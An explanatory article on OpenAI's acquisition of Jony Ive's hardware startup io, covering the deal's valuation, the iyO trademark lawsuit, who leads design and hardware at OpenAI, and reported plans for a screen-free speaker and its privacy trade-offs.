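# Jony Ive, OpenAI's purchase of io, and who leads design at OpenAI

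## What OpenAI bought and what stayed independent

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, and Sam Altman is its chief executive. Jony Ive is the British designer who ran Apple's design team when it made the iPhone. He left Apple in 2019 and set up a design firm, LoveFrom. In May 2025 Altman and Ive announced that OpenAI would take over io, a young hardware company, in a deal that valued io at about $6.5 billion. It was OpenAI's largest acquisition at the time.

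OpenAI bought io but not LoveFrom, Ive's design firm. Ive founded the startup io Products, Inc. in 2024 with Scott Cannon, Evans Hankey and Tang Tan to build devices for use with AI. All 55 of its employees moved to OpenAI as part of the sale. LoveFrom, which Ive founded in 2019, does design work for OpenAI but remains independent, and Ive did not join OpenAI.

Many reports blur the line between what OpenAI bought and what stayed independent. On the day of the announcement, Kopytoff, Kahn and Oreskovic (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's hiring of legendary former Apple design boss Jony Ive* that Ive and his team would "now join OpenAI", which was true of io's staff but wrong about Ive. In the part of the announcement dated 21 May, Altman and Ive (2025), in *A letter from Sam & Jony*, wrote only that Ive and LoveFrom would "assume deep design and creative responsibilities across OpenAI", which a reader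 could easily take for a job. OpenAI added the words "remain independent" in an update on 9 July, once the merger was complete.

### From collaboration to merger

Altman and Ive date their work together to 2023, when LoveFrom "quietly began collaborating" with OpenAI. 9to5Mac's *Sam Altman and Jony Ive lose appeal over 'io' name* describes court filings showing that they settled on the name "io" in the middle of that year. By their account, their ideas then outgrew an informal arrangement and needed "an entirely new company", and Ive founded io in 2024. In September 2024 the New York Times reported that Ive and LoveFrom were working with OpenAI on a device.

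io raised $225 million in 2024. Its backers included Sutter Hill Ventures, the Emerson Collective, SV Angel, Maverick Ventures and Thrive Capital. Thrive put in about $30 million, according to a person familiar with the deal who spoke to The Information. Thrive was also one of OpenAI's biggest outside shareholders, so it had money on both sides of the later sale. Altman reportedly held no shares in io. OpenAI did: its Startup Fund invested in 2024, and late that year OpenAI acquired a 23% stake. By May 2025, then, OpenAI was buying out the other owners of a company it already knew from the inside.

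OpenAI announced the purchase on 21 May 2025 with a letter on its website and a nine-minute film of Altman and Ive talking in a San Francisco café. The letter is short and mostly about feeling. It gives the history above, names the four founders, and says that a team of engineers, scientists and manufacturing experts will join OpenAI to work more closely with its researchers, engineers and product staff. In the letter, Altman and Ive do not give a price, mention OpenAI's existing stake, or give Ive a title. They describe no product beyond promising ones that "inspire, empower and enable". In the film, Altman mentions taking home a prototype but does not describe it.

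The merger closed on 9 July 2025. Reports that date the acquisition to May are dating the announcement.

### The price

The figures come from press reports and one adviser to the deal. OpenAI agreed to pay about $5 billion for the 77% of io it did not already own. Dividing $5 billion by 0.77 gives $6.49 billion for the whole company, which matches the $6.5 billion in most headlines. Daily Journal's *9th Circuit backs iyO in trademark fight with OpenAI over io name* attributes the $6.5 billion figure to Cooley LLP, a law firm that advised on the deal.

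The deal valued io at $6.5 billion, but OpenAI paid about $5 billion in 2025, all in its own shares. Investors had recently valued OpenAI at $300 billion, as Kopytoff and colleagues noted. At that valuation, $5 billion of shares equals about 1.7% of the company. The deal slightly reduced existing shareholders' percentage stakes in OpenAI and used none of the company's cash. The sellers' gains were on paper, since the value of their shares depends on what OpenAI turns out to be worth.

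Some outlets, including the Financial Times, put the price at $6.4 billion, probably because of rounding rather than a different account of the deal. A payment of $4.93 billion, which a news story would round to $5 billion, implies a total value of $6.4 billion. Truncating $6.49 billion to one decimal place also gives $6.4 billion.

It is less clear what OpenAI paid for its first stake, the 23% it bought in late 2024. The commonly cited figure is $1.5 billion, which is also about what 23% of io was worth at the May 2025 price of $6.5 billion. Either OpenAI bought both stakes at the same valuation, or someone calculated the figure from the later price. The second explanation is at least as plausible. If it is right, the price of the first stake is unknown, and OpenAI may have spent well under $6.5 billion in total.

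Ive reportedly owned 11% of io. If that is a share of the whole company, it was worth about $715 million in the deal, or roughly 0.25% of OpenAI. Ive and LoveFrom are independent in the sense that OpenAI does not employ him or own the firm, but if these numbers are right, the sale gave Ive a large personal interest in OpenAI's success.

### How OpenAI lost the name

OpenAI also acquired the name io, but within a month a judge had stopped it from selling devices under that name. The startup iyO, whose name sounds the same, had challenged OpenAI's use of it. iyO, led by Jason Rugolo, was developing a $999 device worn in the ears and fitted to each buyer, which it calls an "audio computer".

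iyO sued io, OpenAI, Altman and Ive on 9 June 2025 for trademark infringement and related wrongs. It alleged that they had known of iyO and its technology since at least 2022 and had discussed investing in it as late as spring 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. It also alleged that OpenAI refused to give up the name when asked, and that iyO's own investors then took fright. The defendants told a different story about the same contacts. In their filings it was Rugolo who approached Altman for funding in early 2025, well after they had chosen the name. Tan, in a declaration that Newswav's *OpenAI scrubs mention of Jony Ive partnership after judge's ruling* quotes, wrote that Rugolo seemed to be raising the name "in bad faith to try to force us to do a deal". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Altman and Ive could have picked the name in 2023 for reasons of their own and still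 have known, when they announced it, that iyO existed.

On 20 June 2025 Judge Trina Thompson, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted a temporary restraining order, an emergency ban meant to preserve the status quo until a fuller hearing. OpenAI took down the letter and the film. Social media users noticed on 22 June and speculated that the deal was in trouble, but spokespeople said the trademark dispute was the reason for the removal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jony Ive Deal Removed From OpenAI Site Over Trademark Suit* (2025). The merger closed less than three weeks later.

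OpenAI then restored the letter, with the July update on top. At least one sentence had changed. It began "The io team" when Kopytoff and colleagues quoted it on 21 May, but begins "The new team" in the restored letter. On 11 July, iyO asked Thompson to hold the defendants in contempt. At the September hearing, covered in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions at Hearing in 'io' Trademark Suit* (2025), Thompson agreed that the language was similar to the old version but questioned whether the post marketed any actual product. She denied the motion. OpenAI could tell the public that it had merged with a company called io, but it could not promote a competing device under that name.

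OpenAI had meanwhile appealed against the restraining order. It argued mainly that there was no dispute yet for a court to decide, because io had not released or advertised anything and would not do so for at least a year. Judge Daniel Bress was unimpressed at the hearing, remarking, "I mean, we've seen the video," according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Skeptical About OpenAI's Bid to Undo 'io' Ban* (2025).

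On 3 December 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the order in *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc* (2025). The three judges reasoned that trademark law covers advertising as well as sales, and that the defendants had designed the film to build anticipation for io's first product. iyO therefore had at least an arguable case that the film itself was an infringing advertisement. The judges held that even without the film, infringement was imminent enough to support iyO's claim, because io had a working prototype, meant it to compete with iyO's product and planned to market it under the disputed name.

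On the merits, iyO relied on a theory of "reverse confusion", in which buyers mistake an older, smaller firm for a famous newcomer. In the usual trademark case, they mistake a newcomer's goods for those of an established brand. Courts in the Ninth Circuit weigh eight factors to assess confusion, and the judges gave most weight to the similarity of the names, which differ by one letter and sound identical, and to how closely the goods were related. Both companies spoke of replacing traditional computers with a more natural way to use AI, and someone at io had described its product in correspondence as "competitive" with iyO's. The remaining factors either favoured iyO or were neutral. As for harm, statements from Rugolo and from investors indicated that io's launch had put iyO's fundraising at risk.

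The ruling is unpublished and sets no precedent. The judges were reviewing an early decision for clear error, so they did not find that OpenAI had infringed anything. They also read the ban as covering only products sufficiently similar to iyO's audio computer, which would still have let OpenAI use the name on an unrelated product.

In February 2026 Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, told the court in a declaration that after a review of product naming the company had decided not to use "io" or "iyO" for any AI hardware. OpenAI asked Judge Thompson to leave the temporary order in place and to move the hearing on a longer ban from April 2026 to January 2027. In March she refused to postpone the hearing. OpenAI had waited more than six months after the acquisition to ask, which she took as a lack of diligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Delay Trademark Suit After Abandoning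 'Io' Name* (2026). The proposed date was also about a month before the earliest launch OpenAI had indicated for its hardware. At the April hearing Thompson called the request "a red flag", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's 'io' Move Is 'Red Flag' in Trademark Suit, Judge Says* (2026).

On 23 April 2026 Thompson granted a preliminary injunction, which restrains the defendants until the lawsuit is decided. Her reasons are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Stopping the disputed conduct after being sued does not end a case unless the defendant shows that the conduct clearly will not resume, and Thompson found that Welinder's declaration did not show this. One of her grounds was eight trademark applications that iyO had found under the name Weynorth Limited. They covered computer hardware,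 and the marks closely resembled both iyO's and the one in the May 2025 announcement. When iyO asked for documents about Weynorth, the defendants objected without saying whether they had any connection to it. At the hearing they told the court that the applications had been abandoned four days earlier. Thompson declined to consider this because it came too late under the court's rules. She made no finding about who was behind Weynorth.

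iyO also had new evidence of confusion, a consumer survey by an expert named Mark Keegan. In it 62.3% of respondents confused the brands. The more useful number is the 24% left after subtracting the rate in a control group, which implies that about 38% of people in the control group were confused too. OpenAI's lawyers objected that the survey left out the OpenAI name and logo, which real buyers would see. They added that more than 35% of the respondents had household incomes under $50,000, an odd sample for a $999 gadget. These are fair points, and Thompson accepted that the choice of respondents might be a flaw. But OpenAI had offered no survey of its own, and the standard for evidence at this stage is low. She let the survey count slightly in iyO's favour without ruling on its method.

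The injunction did little practical harm to OpenAI, which had already renounced the name. Thompson similarly cited earlier cases to say that an injunction does little harm to a defendant who sincerely means to comply.

In July 2025 iyO also sued Dan Sargent, one of its former executives, in a California state court over his meetings with Tan. The suit accused Sargent of breach of contract and of misappropriating trade secrets, meaning commercially valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to protect. Fortune (2025) reported Rugolo as saying that the real targets were "those whom we believe preyed on him". On 13 March 2026 iyO added trade-secret claims to the federal case, with Tan and another OpenAI company as new defendants. It alleged that Tan had obtained confidential information about its technology and designs through a former iyO executive. MacTech's *Federal court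 issues preliminary injunction against OpenAI* (2026) describes a "highly coordinated timeline", but this description comes from iyO's own pleading. The injunction of April 2026 rests only on the trademark claim and does not support the trade-secret claims.

The defendants asked Thompson to strike or dismiss the amended complaint. They argued that some of iyO's approaches to them were unsolicited information and requests for investment, according to 9to5Mac. If so, iyO volunteered at least part of what it later accused them of taking. They had also told the court in 2025 that io's first product would not be an in-ear device, which affects how useful iyO's designs would have been to them.

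Thompson was due to hear the motion to dismiss on 28 July 2026. The day before, both sides notified her that they had reached a settlement in principle, without disclosing its terms. She paused the case and gave them until 6 August to file for dismissal or report on their progress, according to 9to5Mac's *iyO's trademark lawsuit against OpenAI and Jony Ive paused over settlement talks* (2026). In case the talks failed, she moved the hearing to 8 September, alongside a separate hearing on OpenAI's request to change or lift the injunction. A dismissal under the settlement would end the case before any court had decided whether OpenAI infringed iyO's trademark or whether Tan took its secrets.

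## Ive's design role and the leaders of the hardware group

Ive directs the design of OpenAI's devices from outside the company. There is no solid public evidence that he leads the design of ChatGPT, OpenAI's other software or its brand. Tang Tan, another of io's founders, runs OpenAI's hardware group, which grew out of the io team.

### What Ive leads

Leading design at a company can mean managing its designers, having the final say on what its products look like, or being their public face. Ive is the public face of OpenAI's devices and seems to have most of the say over their form, but he does not manage OpenAI's staff.

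Ive shares the public role with Altman. Together they signed the letter, appeared in the film, and gave an interview on stage in November 2025. OpenAI hired Ha Thai from Meta in June 2026 as vice president of communications for devices, a job that included working with LoveFrom, according to AI Brief's *OpenAI hires Ha Thai to lead communications for devices* (2026).

Ive is not an OpenAI employee, but the people who came over from io are. *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (Forlini and Herrera, 2026) nonetheless describes Ive as "spearheading" the project, and that distinction is probably blurred in daily work. In January 2026, 9to5Mac reported that Janum Trivedi, who built several of the iPad's multitasking features at Apple, had joined a joint OpenAI and LoveFrom design team. Ive could be directing people on that team without being anyone's manager at OpenAI.

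Product design reportedly remains with LoveFrom, while OpenAI's own device team turns the designs into working hardware and software. The best evidence for this is a February 2026 report by The Information, which heise's *OpenAI* summarises. Ticong (2026) writes in *OpenAI's First AI Device Could Be a Smart Speaker* that control over look and feel sits "largely" with LoveFrom, but that article also draws on The Information, so the two count as one piece of evidence. The arrangement reportedly causes tension because LoveFrom is slow to revise its designs and shares little about how it arrives at them. This tension makes the account more believable, since OpenAI's engineers would have less to complain about if they could change the designs themselves.

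The contract between OpenAI and LoveFrom is not public, so outsiders do not know what happens when Ive and Altman disagree. OpenAI pays for the engineering and manufacturing and can presumably refuse to build something. Ive's say over what a device looks like does not let him decide whether it goes on sale.

Ive's role at OpenAI is much narrower than the one he held at Apple. As Apple's chief design officer from 2015 to 2019, he was one of the company's top executives, with authority over the look of both its hardware and its software. At OpenAI he has no executive title, his documented authority covers only the devices, and he runs a separate firm with other clients.

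But Ive's formal position didn't reflect his power at Apple either. Fortune recounts that he once officially reported to the head of the hardware division, but regularly had lunch with Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder, and often visited him at home. Jobs said that nobody at Apple could tell Ive what to do. Ive's standing at OpenAI appears to depend similarly on his relationship with Altman. Forlini and Herrera report that the two regularly visit each other's offices to keep up with the hardware and other business. Such a relationship can give Ive more influence than a job title would, but only while it lasts and Altman has time for it as he prepares to take OpenAI public.

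### How far "across OpenAI" reaches

Altman and Ive gave LoveFrom responsibilities that probably extend beyond devices. In May 2025, Value the Markets' *OpenAI recruits legendary iPhone designer Jony Ive to work on AI hardware* quoted the wording as "across OpenAI and io". Since the phrase lists io separately, "OpenAI" presumably meant the rest of the company. Wallpaper's *Welcome to io* took it that way and concluded that the deal effectively made Ive the "de facto design leader or chief creative officer of ChatGPT".

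The people known to lead that work are OpenAI employees. *OpenAI's Head of Design* (Rachitsky, 2026) introduces Ian Silber as the company's head of product design, who has led the design of ChatGPT and of Codex, its coding agent. Silber, who previously worked at Instagram, argued in a conversation with The Deep View that designers now have to think of an AI model as part of their material rather than as something behind the interface. His department has its own managers. OpenAI's job advertisement *Product Design Manager, Growth* is for someone to lead eight or more product designers who work on attracting and keeping ChatGPT's consumer users.

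Shannon Jager, a creative director at OpenAI, leads brand identity and events, according to *Shannon Jager*, a profile by the British design and advertising association D&AD. Jager helped shape the systems behind the company's wordmark, "Blossom" symbol and typography. Campaign India's *OpenAI hires creative leadership from Google and Apple* reports that OpenAI hired creative heads for marketing from outside the company, including a former chief creative officer of Verizon who now leads creative work aimed at developers and businesses.

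Even some physical products may fall outside LoveFrom's work. OpenAI has advertised for a lead industrial designer for robotics, who would help define "the identity of an entirely new class of products" and work with engineers from first concept through manufacturing. LoveFrom does industrial design itself and might still advise whoever gets the job, but OpenAI evidently wants someone in-house to do it.

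More than a year after the merger, the devices are the only OpenAI work that reporting firmly connects to LoveFrom. The firm is secretive and could still be involved in ChatGPT or the brand, and Ive could be advising Altman on unannounced software. Wallpaper's description of Ive as ChatGPT's design leader was a guess from the wording of the letter, and what is known about Silber's job counts against it.

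### The leaders of the hardware group

Tan is OpenAI's chief hardware officer and reports to Altman, according to Notebookcheck. He spent about 25 years at Apple. *OpenAI engineer's 'LOL' moment set stage for legal fight with Apple* (Gurman, 2026) reports that Tan became known for his work on early Mac laptops and iPods, then took charge of product design for the original iPhone and later led design work on the Apple Watch. According to MacRumors' *Another Apple Designer Joins Jony Ive to Work on Hardware for OpenAI* (2023), by the end of his time at Apple he was a vice president who was also responsible for AirPods and reported to John Ternus, then head of hardware engineering. Some of Apple's designers had wanted Tan to get Ternus's job in 2021.

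The "product design" in Tan's old job title at Apple is largely engineering, concerned with how parts fit together inside a case and how a factory can make them. Ive's industrial designers decided what the case looked like. The division of work between LoveFrom and the hardware group therefore resembles the one Ive and Tan knew at Apple, except that the two teams now belong to different companies.

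Tan told Apple in late 2023 that he was leaving and stayed until February 2024 to hand over his work. Before io existed, the plan was for him to lead hardware engineering on the OpenAI project from within LoveFrom. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, io, Tan and another former employee over alleged theft of trade secrets. OpenAI said it knew of no evidence that the claims had merit.

Evans Hankey succeeded Ive as head of industrial design at Apple and left in 2023, after only a few years in the job. Fortune (2023) reported that Apple had no obvious replacement for her, partly because about 14 members of Ive's old team had left since 2019. Of io's other founders, Hankey has the background closest to Ive's. If LoveFrom controls the form of the devices, it is unclear how much of that design work is left for her at OpenAI.

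Scott Cannon was a manufacturing manager at Apple until 2010. He then co-created Mailbox, a popular email app that Dropbox bought, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Gruber (2025). Hankey's and Cannon's current titles and reporting lines are not clear from public accounts.

It is also unclear how Tan's job relates to that of Peter Welinder, the OpenAI vice president who told the trademark court in February 2026 that the company had dropped the io name. In May 2025 OpenAI said that Welinder, who had run its robotics research in the early years and later a team exploring new products, would lead the new io division. The reports of Tan's title and direct line to Altman came after the merger. Either OpenAI changed its plan during 2025 or the two have divided the work.

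Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, took over the product organisation in April 2026 when the executive in charge, Fidji Simo, went on medical leave. By May he had officially taken over product strategy, and Thibault Sottiaux of Codex was leading a central product team, according to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*. It is unclear whether Brockman has any authority over hardware. He also reports to Altman, so Altman is the only executive known to be above both Tan and the head of product.

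Several senior people left OpenAI during 2026. *Data center leader leaves OpenAI, latest in wave of high-level departures* (Hess, 2026) covers one exit in August. Tan was still chief hardware officer in July, and there is no sign that he had left by early December. It is unconfirmed whether Hankey and Cannon have stayed or left.

### From ten people to more than 400

The venture had ten employees in September 2024, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive Confirms Involvement in AI Hardware Project With OpenAI*, which summarises a New York Times profile of Ive. It had 55 when OpenAI agreed to buy it in May 2025. By February 2026 more than 200 people at OpenAI were working on devices, a person with knowledge of the plans told The Information. Forlini and Herrera put the hardware team at more than 400 in July 2026. That is about 9% of the roughly 4,500 employees The Information counted at OpenAI that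 month.

If the last two headcounts measure the same thing, the group doubled in five months. During that period, in March 2026, Simo told staff that OpenAI would concentrate on its core business and not be "distracted by side quests", but management evidently did not count devices among them.

Many of the recruits came from Apple. Matt Theobald, a manufacturing design specialist, had spent 17 years there, and Cyrus Daniel Irani, who designed interfaces for Siri, had spent 15. The Decoder reports that OpenAI offered them stock, less bureaucracy and more collaboration. In the autumn of 2025 the group hired about 40 people in one month. The headline of TBPN Digest's *OpenAI poaches ~40 Apple hardware engineers in a month* (2025) describes them all as Apple engineers, but the article, citing Bloomberg, says only that many came from Apple. In June 2026 OpenAI hired Paul Meade, who had been in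 charge of Apple's smart glasses.

Apple's lawsuit claims that more than 400 former Apple employees work across OpenAI. Some of them are probably not in hardware, since The Information found that OpenAI had also been hiring from Apple's AI research team. Apple's figure is similar to the size of the hardware group, but it does not show that nearly everyone in the group came from Apple.

The group works in io's original building in San Francisco's Jackson Square, across town from OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay. This is somewhat at odds with the letter, in which Altman and Ive wrote that one purpose of the merger was to work more closely with OpenAI's researchers and product teams. The location does keep the engineers near LoveFrom's studio, which is in the same neighbourhood. Ive spent $90 million on property there, including the 32,000-square-foot building that the venture occupied in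 2024. If the group is still in that building and Ive has not sold it, he is OpenAI's landlord.

### LoveFrom's methods and the risk of a clash

LoveFrom has 50 to 60 employees in San Francisco, including colour specialists and sculptors who build product models by hand. Forlini and Herrera say that colleagues regularly exchange thank-you notes and small presents they designed themselves, a custom from Apple's design studio. LoveFrom starts projects slowly. It spent months on research and produced four thick books on subjects such as "speed" before designing anything for the Luce, Ferrari's first fully electric car.

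The schedule for OpenAI's first device is not unusually slow compared with LoveFrom's work for Ferrari. Ferrari announced that partnership in September 2021 and unveiled the finished car more than four and a half years later, in May 2026, to mixed reviews. LoveFrom began working with OpenAI in 2023, and according to court documents cited by heise, the first device will appear in early 2027 at the earliest. A speaker is far simpler than a car, but nobody had decided what OpenAI's product would be when the work began.

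LoveFrom has also designed for Airbnb since 2020, released a clothing collection with Moncler in 2024, and produced an auctioneer's rostrum for Christie's in March 2026. A firm of 60 people cannot give all these clients its full attention. Clive Grinyer, who has known Ive since they worked together at the London firm Tangerine, is less worried about Ive himself. He told Forlini and Herrera that Ive becomes "laser-focused" and has no time for anything else. The Luce was the largest competing project, and Ive should have more time for OpenAI now that its design is finished.

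A former colleague from both Apple and LoveFrom gave a similar account, saying that Ive pushed the studio further than many thought necessary but that the product was always better for it. Staff also liked him for shielding them from pressure over cost and deadlines. Both sources are friendly to Ive, and the qualities his designers valued may be the same ones that frustrate OpenAI's engineers. The studio he protected at Apple was part of the company, so executives above him could weigh its wishes against the schedule. His studio is now a separate business with OpenAI as its client, and the engineers waiting for a revised drawing work for that client.

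Soon after the deal, The Information predicted a culture clash between OpenAI and io, a startup full of Apple veterans used to trying countless ideas before settling on one. But some of io's own employees had already complained that it was too slow to settle on ideas, according to a person who had spoken to them, so the impatience did not begin with OpenAI's software people. The Apple veterans also differ in pace. A former colleague of Tan's told Gurman that Tan was known for moving fast and taking risks. The friction may come less from differences between Apple and OpenAI habits than from the old difference between the people who design a product and the people who have to get it made. The work has continued despite the friction, and by July 2026 the design of the first device was final, a source familiar with the plans told Forlini and Herrera.

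## The planned devices: stated aims and reported designs

Altman and Ive have often described how their devices should feel to use but have said very little about what the devices are. They promise a family of products that would distract users less than a phone does and have much more information about them. The details of the first device come from unnamed sources, who describe it as a portable speaker with a camera and no screen. In court, OpenAI has ruled out a few alternatives and given an earliest shipping date.

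### What OpenAI's leaders and Ive have said in public

In their May 2025 letter, Altman and Ive complained that people still use computers through "traditional products and interfaces", even though computers can now see, think and understand. Fortune reported that Altman, in the film released with the letter, called the prototype "the coolest piece of technology that the world will have ever seen". Ive was more modest at OpenAI's developer conference that October, saying that the devices "should make us happy" and make people "more peaceful, and less anxious", according to TechRepublic's *Jony Ive*.

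The fullest account came in the joint interview of November 2025. The interviewer, Laurene Powell Jobs, was an old friend of Ive's whose Emerson Collective had invested in io, so she did not press them hard. Altman compared using today's devices to walking through Times Square, and using the new one to sitting in "the most beautiful cabin by a lake". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s first device is iPhone-level revolutionary*, explains that the device would gather context, meaning information it can sense or remember about its user and surroundings and pass to an AI model. It would use this context to decide what to filter out and when to ask for the user's input. Altman said that people would come to trust it over time, and that it would have "contextual awareness of your whole life".

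Altman also said that AI can do so much for people that "so much can fall away", and praised Ive for removing everything the device did not need. But their discussions had begun with a much less minimal idea, a device able to "know everything you've ever thought about, read, said", according to Axios' *Jony Ive, Sam Altman* (2025). Ive talked mostly about how the object should feel. He likes sophisticated products that people use "almost without thought", as "just tools". He once told Altman they would know the design was right when people wanted to lick it or bite it. One earlier prototype excited Altman but failed that test. Ive also insisted that the product bring people joy, which Altman at first dismissed because he thought people just want to be efficient.

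Ive's interest in calmer devices may come partly from regret. "I think he feels some responsibility for what happened with the iPhone," his friend Clive Grinyer told Forlini and Herrera, calling the phone a "gateway to this terrible world". They add that Ive reportedly wants to make amends for screen addiction and toxic social media. Grinyer is interpreting Ive's motives. In the letter, Ive described himself as "anxious and excited about the responsibility of the substantial work ahead", referring to the new devices, not the phone.

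In July 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the journalist Joanna Stern that the company was building a "family of devices". He neither confirmed nor denied reports of a speaker. When asked whether the device would need a screen, he replied, "We'll just have to see." This sounds more like avoiding the question than hinting at a screen, though 9to5Mac's *Jony Ive’s first OpenAI hardware device sounds rather like … a HomePad* treats it as a possible hint.

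### What OpenAI has told the courts

OpenAI has been more specific in the trademark case brought by iyO. Tang Tan said in a 2025 declaration that the design was not final, but that the product was "not an in-ear device, nor a wearable device". In February 2026 Peter Welinder told the court that OpenAI would not ship its first device to customers before the end of February 2027. OpenAI had not yet made any packaging or marketing materials for it, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026).

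Both statements helped OpenAI's case. Tan had reason to stress the difference from iyO's earpiece, and a distant launch made any harm to iyO look less urgent. But lying to a court is risky, and these are the firmest facts about the device on record. Tan was describing only one product, so his words do not rule out earbuds or glasses later in the family. Welinder gave the earliest possible launch date, not a planned one.

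### The first device, according to unnamed sources

The earliest leak came from a May 2025 call with OpenAI's staff, which The Wall Street Journal reviewed. On the call, Altman and Ive described a pocket-sized device without a screen that would be aware of its user's surroundings and life. According to MacRumors' *Details Leak About Jony Ive's OpenAI Device Set for 2026 Release* (2025), it would be a "third core device" alongside a laptop and a phone. Altman and Ive said it was not a phone or a pair of glasses, and Ive apparently did not want to make a wearable.

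In February 2026 The Information reported that the first product would be a smart speaker with a camera, priced between $200 and $300. It would recognise faces, somewhat as an iPhone does when it unlocks, and let people buy things. In an internal presentation to OpenAI staff, the speaker observed its users and suggested ways to reach their goals, such as going to bed early before a morning meeting. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) adds that Evans Hankey was leading industrial design, while Ive made the final call on almost every design choice. If so, Ive's stated aims should strongly influence the finished device.

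In July, Bloomberg's sources described a speaker with a rechargeable battery that people could carry from room to room. It would play music, control appliances, answer questions and respond to messages. It would learn about its owner from personal information such as emails, and mechanical parts would move on their own to make it seem alive. *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people inside OpenAI call it a computer built for AI, not a speaker.

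In August, Bloomberg reported that the speaker would be shaped like a doughnut, about the size of a hockey puck, and made of high-quality metal. Its parts would move when it responds, and lights would come on when it is listening. The reported price was now $300 to $400, as TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) notes. OpenAI may have raised its planned price since February, or the two newsrooms may have had sources with different information. The price could still change before the device goes on sale.

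Dozens of articles describe this speaker, but most trace back to reports by Bloomberg or The Information. The two agree on the main points, and neither contradicts Tan's declaration. A puck-sized speaker also matches the "pocket-sized" device described in the leaked call. The general description is therefore probably right. Details such as face recognition, which The Information reported, are less certain.

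The first hardware OpenAI sold was Codex Micro, a $230 keypad for programmers made with the keyboard company Work Louder. It reached customers in July 2026, ahead of the planned speaker.

### The lamp, the glasses and the phone

The Information also reported that OpenAI was working on a smart lamp and considering glasses, neither of which would be ready before 2028. Both were at an early stage, and OpenAI could still cancel them. Forlini and Herrera mention rumours of a pin. In January 2026 there were reports of earbuds code-named Sweetpea, which cannot be the first device if Tan's description still holds.

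Most of what has been reported about the phone is a forecast by Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who studies electronics supply chains. He wrote in April 2026 that OpenAI was developing a phone in which AI agents would replace separate apps. He first expected mass production in 2028, then moved it up to the first half of 2027. MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026) reports that he projected shipments of about 30 million phones over 2027 and 2028 if development stays on track. OpenAI has confirmed none of this. Altman and Ive told staff in 2025 that their device was not a phone, but they were talking about the first product.

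Kuo's reasoning is worth taking seriously even if his forecast turns out wrong. He argues that only a phone captures a person's full situation in real time, including where they are, what they are doing and whom they are talking to. A kitchen speaker can't detect what its owner does after leaving for work. To cover anything close to "your whole life", it would need data from emails, past ChatGPT conversations or other devices. The first product may well fall short of what Altman promised in November 2025.

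### How 2026 became 2027

In 2025, OpenAI publicly promised to show its work the following year, but did not promise to have a device on sale by then. The film included the text "We look forward to sharing our work with you next year", according to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026). Reports of the leaked staff call gave late 2026 as the target for a launch. In the iyO case, members of the io team said only that the device would not ship until "at least" 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI court filings just revealed new details on AI device*. When Powell Jobs asked in November 2025 when people would see the devices, Ive said he thought it would take "even less than" two years, which allowed for a date as late as the autumn of 2027.

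In January 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company was "on track" to unveil its first device in the second half of the year. He called this the "most likely" timeline and did not promise that the device would go on sale in 2026. Welinder's statement about February 2027 came a few weeks later. Many outlets reported it as a delay, which it was relative to the target of shipping in 2026. It was still consistent with Lehane's statement, since OpenAI could show the device in late 2026 and ship it the following year.

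That was still the plan in July, after Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI hardware timeline reportedly unchanged after Apple trade secret theft lawsuit* (2026). Later that month, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman argued that the lawsuit was already slowing the work because it discouraged Apple engineers from interviewing at OpenAI and made suppliers wary. Brockman said only that the hardware was "coming soon", according to Android Authority's *Not just one* (2026). In August, Bloomberg gave the date only as 2027.

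There was news about the device in the autumn, but no launch. On 14 October OpenAI alleged in court that an employee who left for Apple had sent more than 100 files about an unreleased product to a personal account and then given senior Apple leaders a presentation about it, according to KSL's *OpenAI employee who left for Apple took files about unreleased device*. Apple says it has rules to stop new staff from using a former employer's confidential information, as The Express Tribune's *OpenAI employee who left for Apple took files about unreleased device* (2026) notes. On 29 November EconoTimes' *OpenAI Accuses Apple of Using Former OpenAI Employee* still called the product unreleased. There was no sign of an unveiling by 5 December, which left OpenAI less than four weeks to meet Lehane's timeline.

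### Can a quiet device also take the initiative?

Suppose Maya has an early meeting tomorrow and the speaker is in her kitchen. It could suggest that she go to bed early, as in the presentation to OpenAI's staff. An alarm set for 10 p.m. could also remind her, but because it uses only the time, it would go off even while she was comforting a friend in tears. Altman says he wants to get rid of interruptions like that.

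To do better than the alarm, the speaker's software has to estimate how likely Maya is to welcome the suggestion at that moment. If an unwelcome interruption does three times as much harm as a welcome one does good, speaking is worthwhile only when the chance of a welcome is above 75%, where the expected benefit (0.75 × 1) equals the expected harm (0.25 × 3). If OpenAI wants a calmer device and counts the harm as nine times the good, the threshold rises to 90%.

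Maya's calendar shows the meeting but not whether she is alone or in the mood for advice. From the calendar alone, the software might estimate a 50% chance that she would welcome a suggestion, so it should stay silent. To judge with enough confidence whether to speak tonight, it needs a camera and microphones to detect who is in the room and whether they are talking, and a memory of how Maya took such suggestions on past evenings.

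Tom has agreed to none of this. To tell that he isn't a member of the household, face-recognition software has to measure his face and compare it with stored faces. It could do this inside the speaker and delete the result immediately, so the device can sense Tom without keeping a record of him. Memory is a harder problem because Maya's side of the conversation makes little sense without Tom's, so a device that stores everything she has said will also store much of what he told her.

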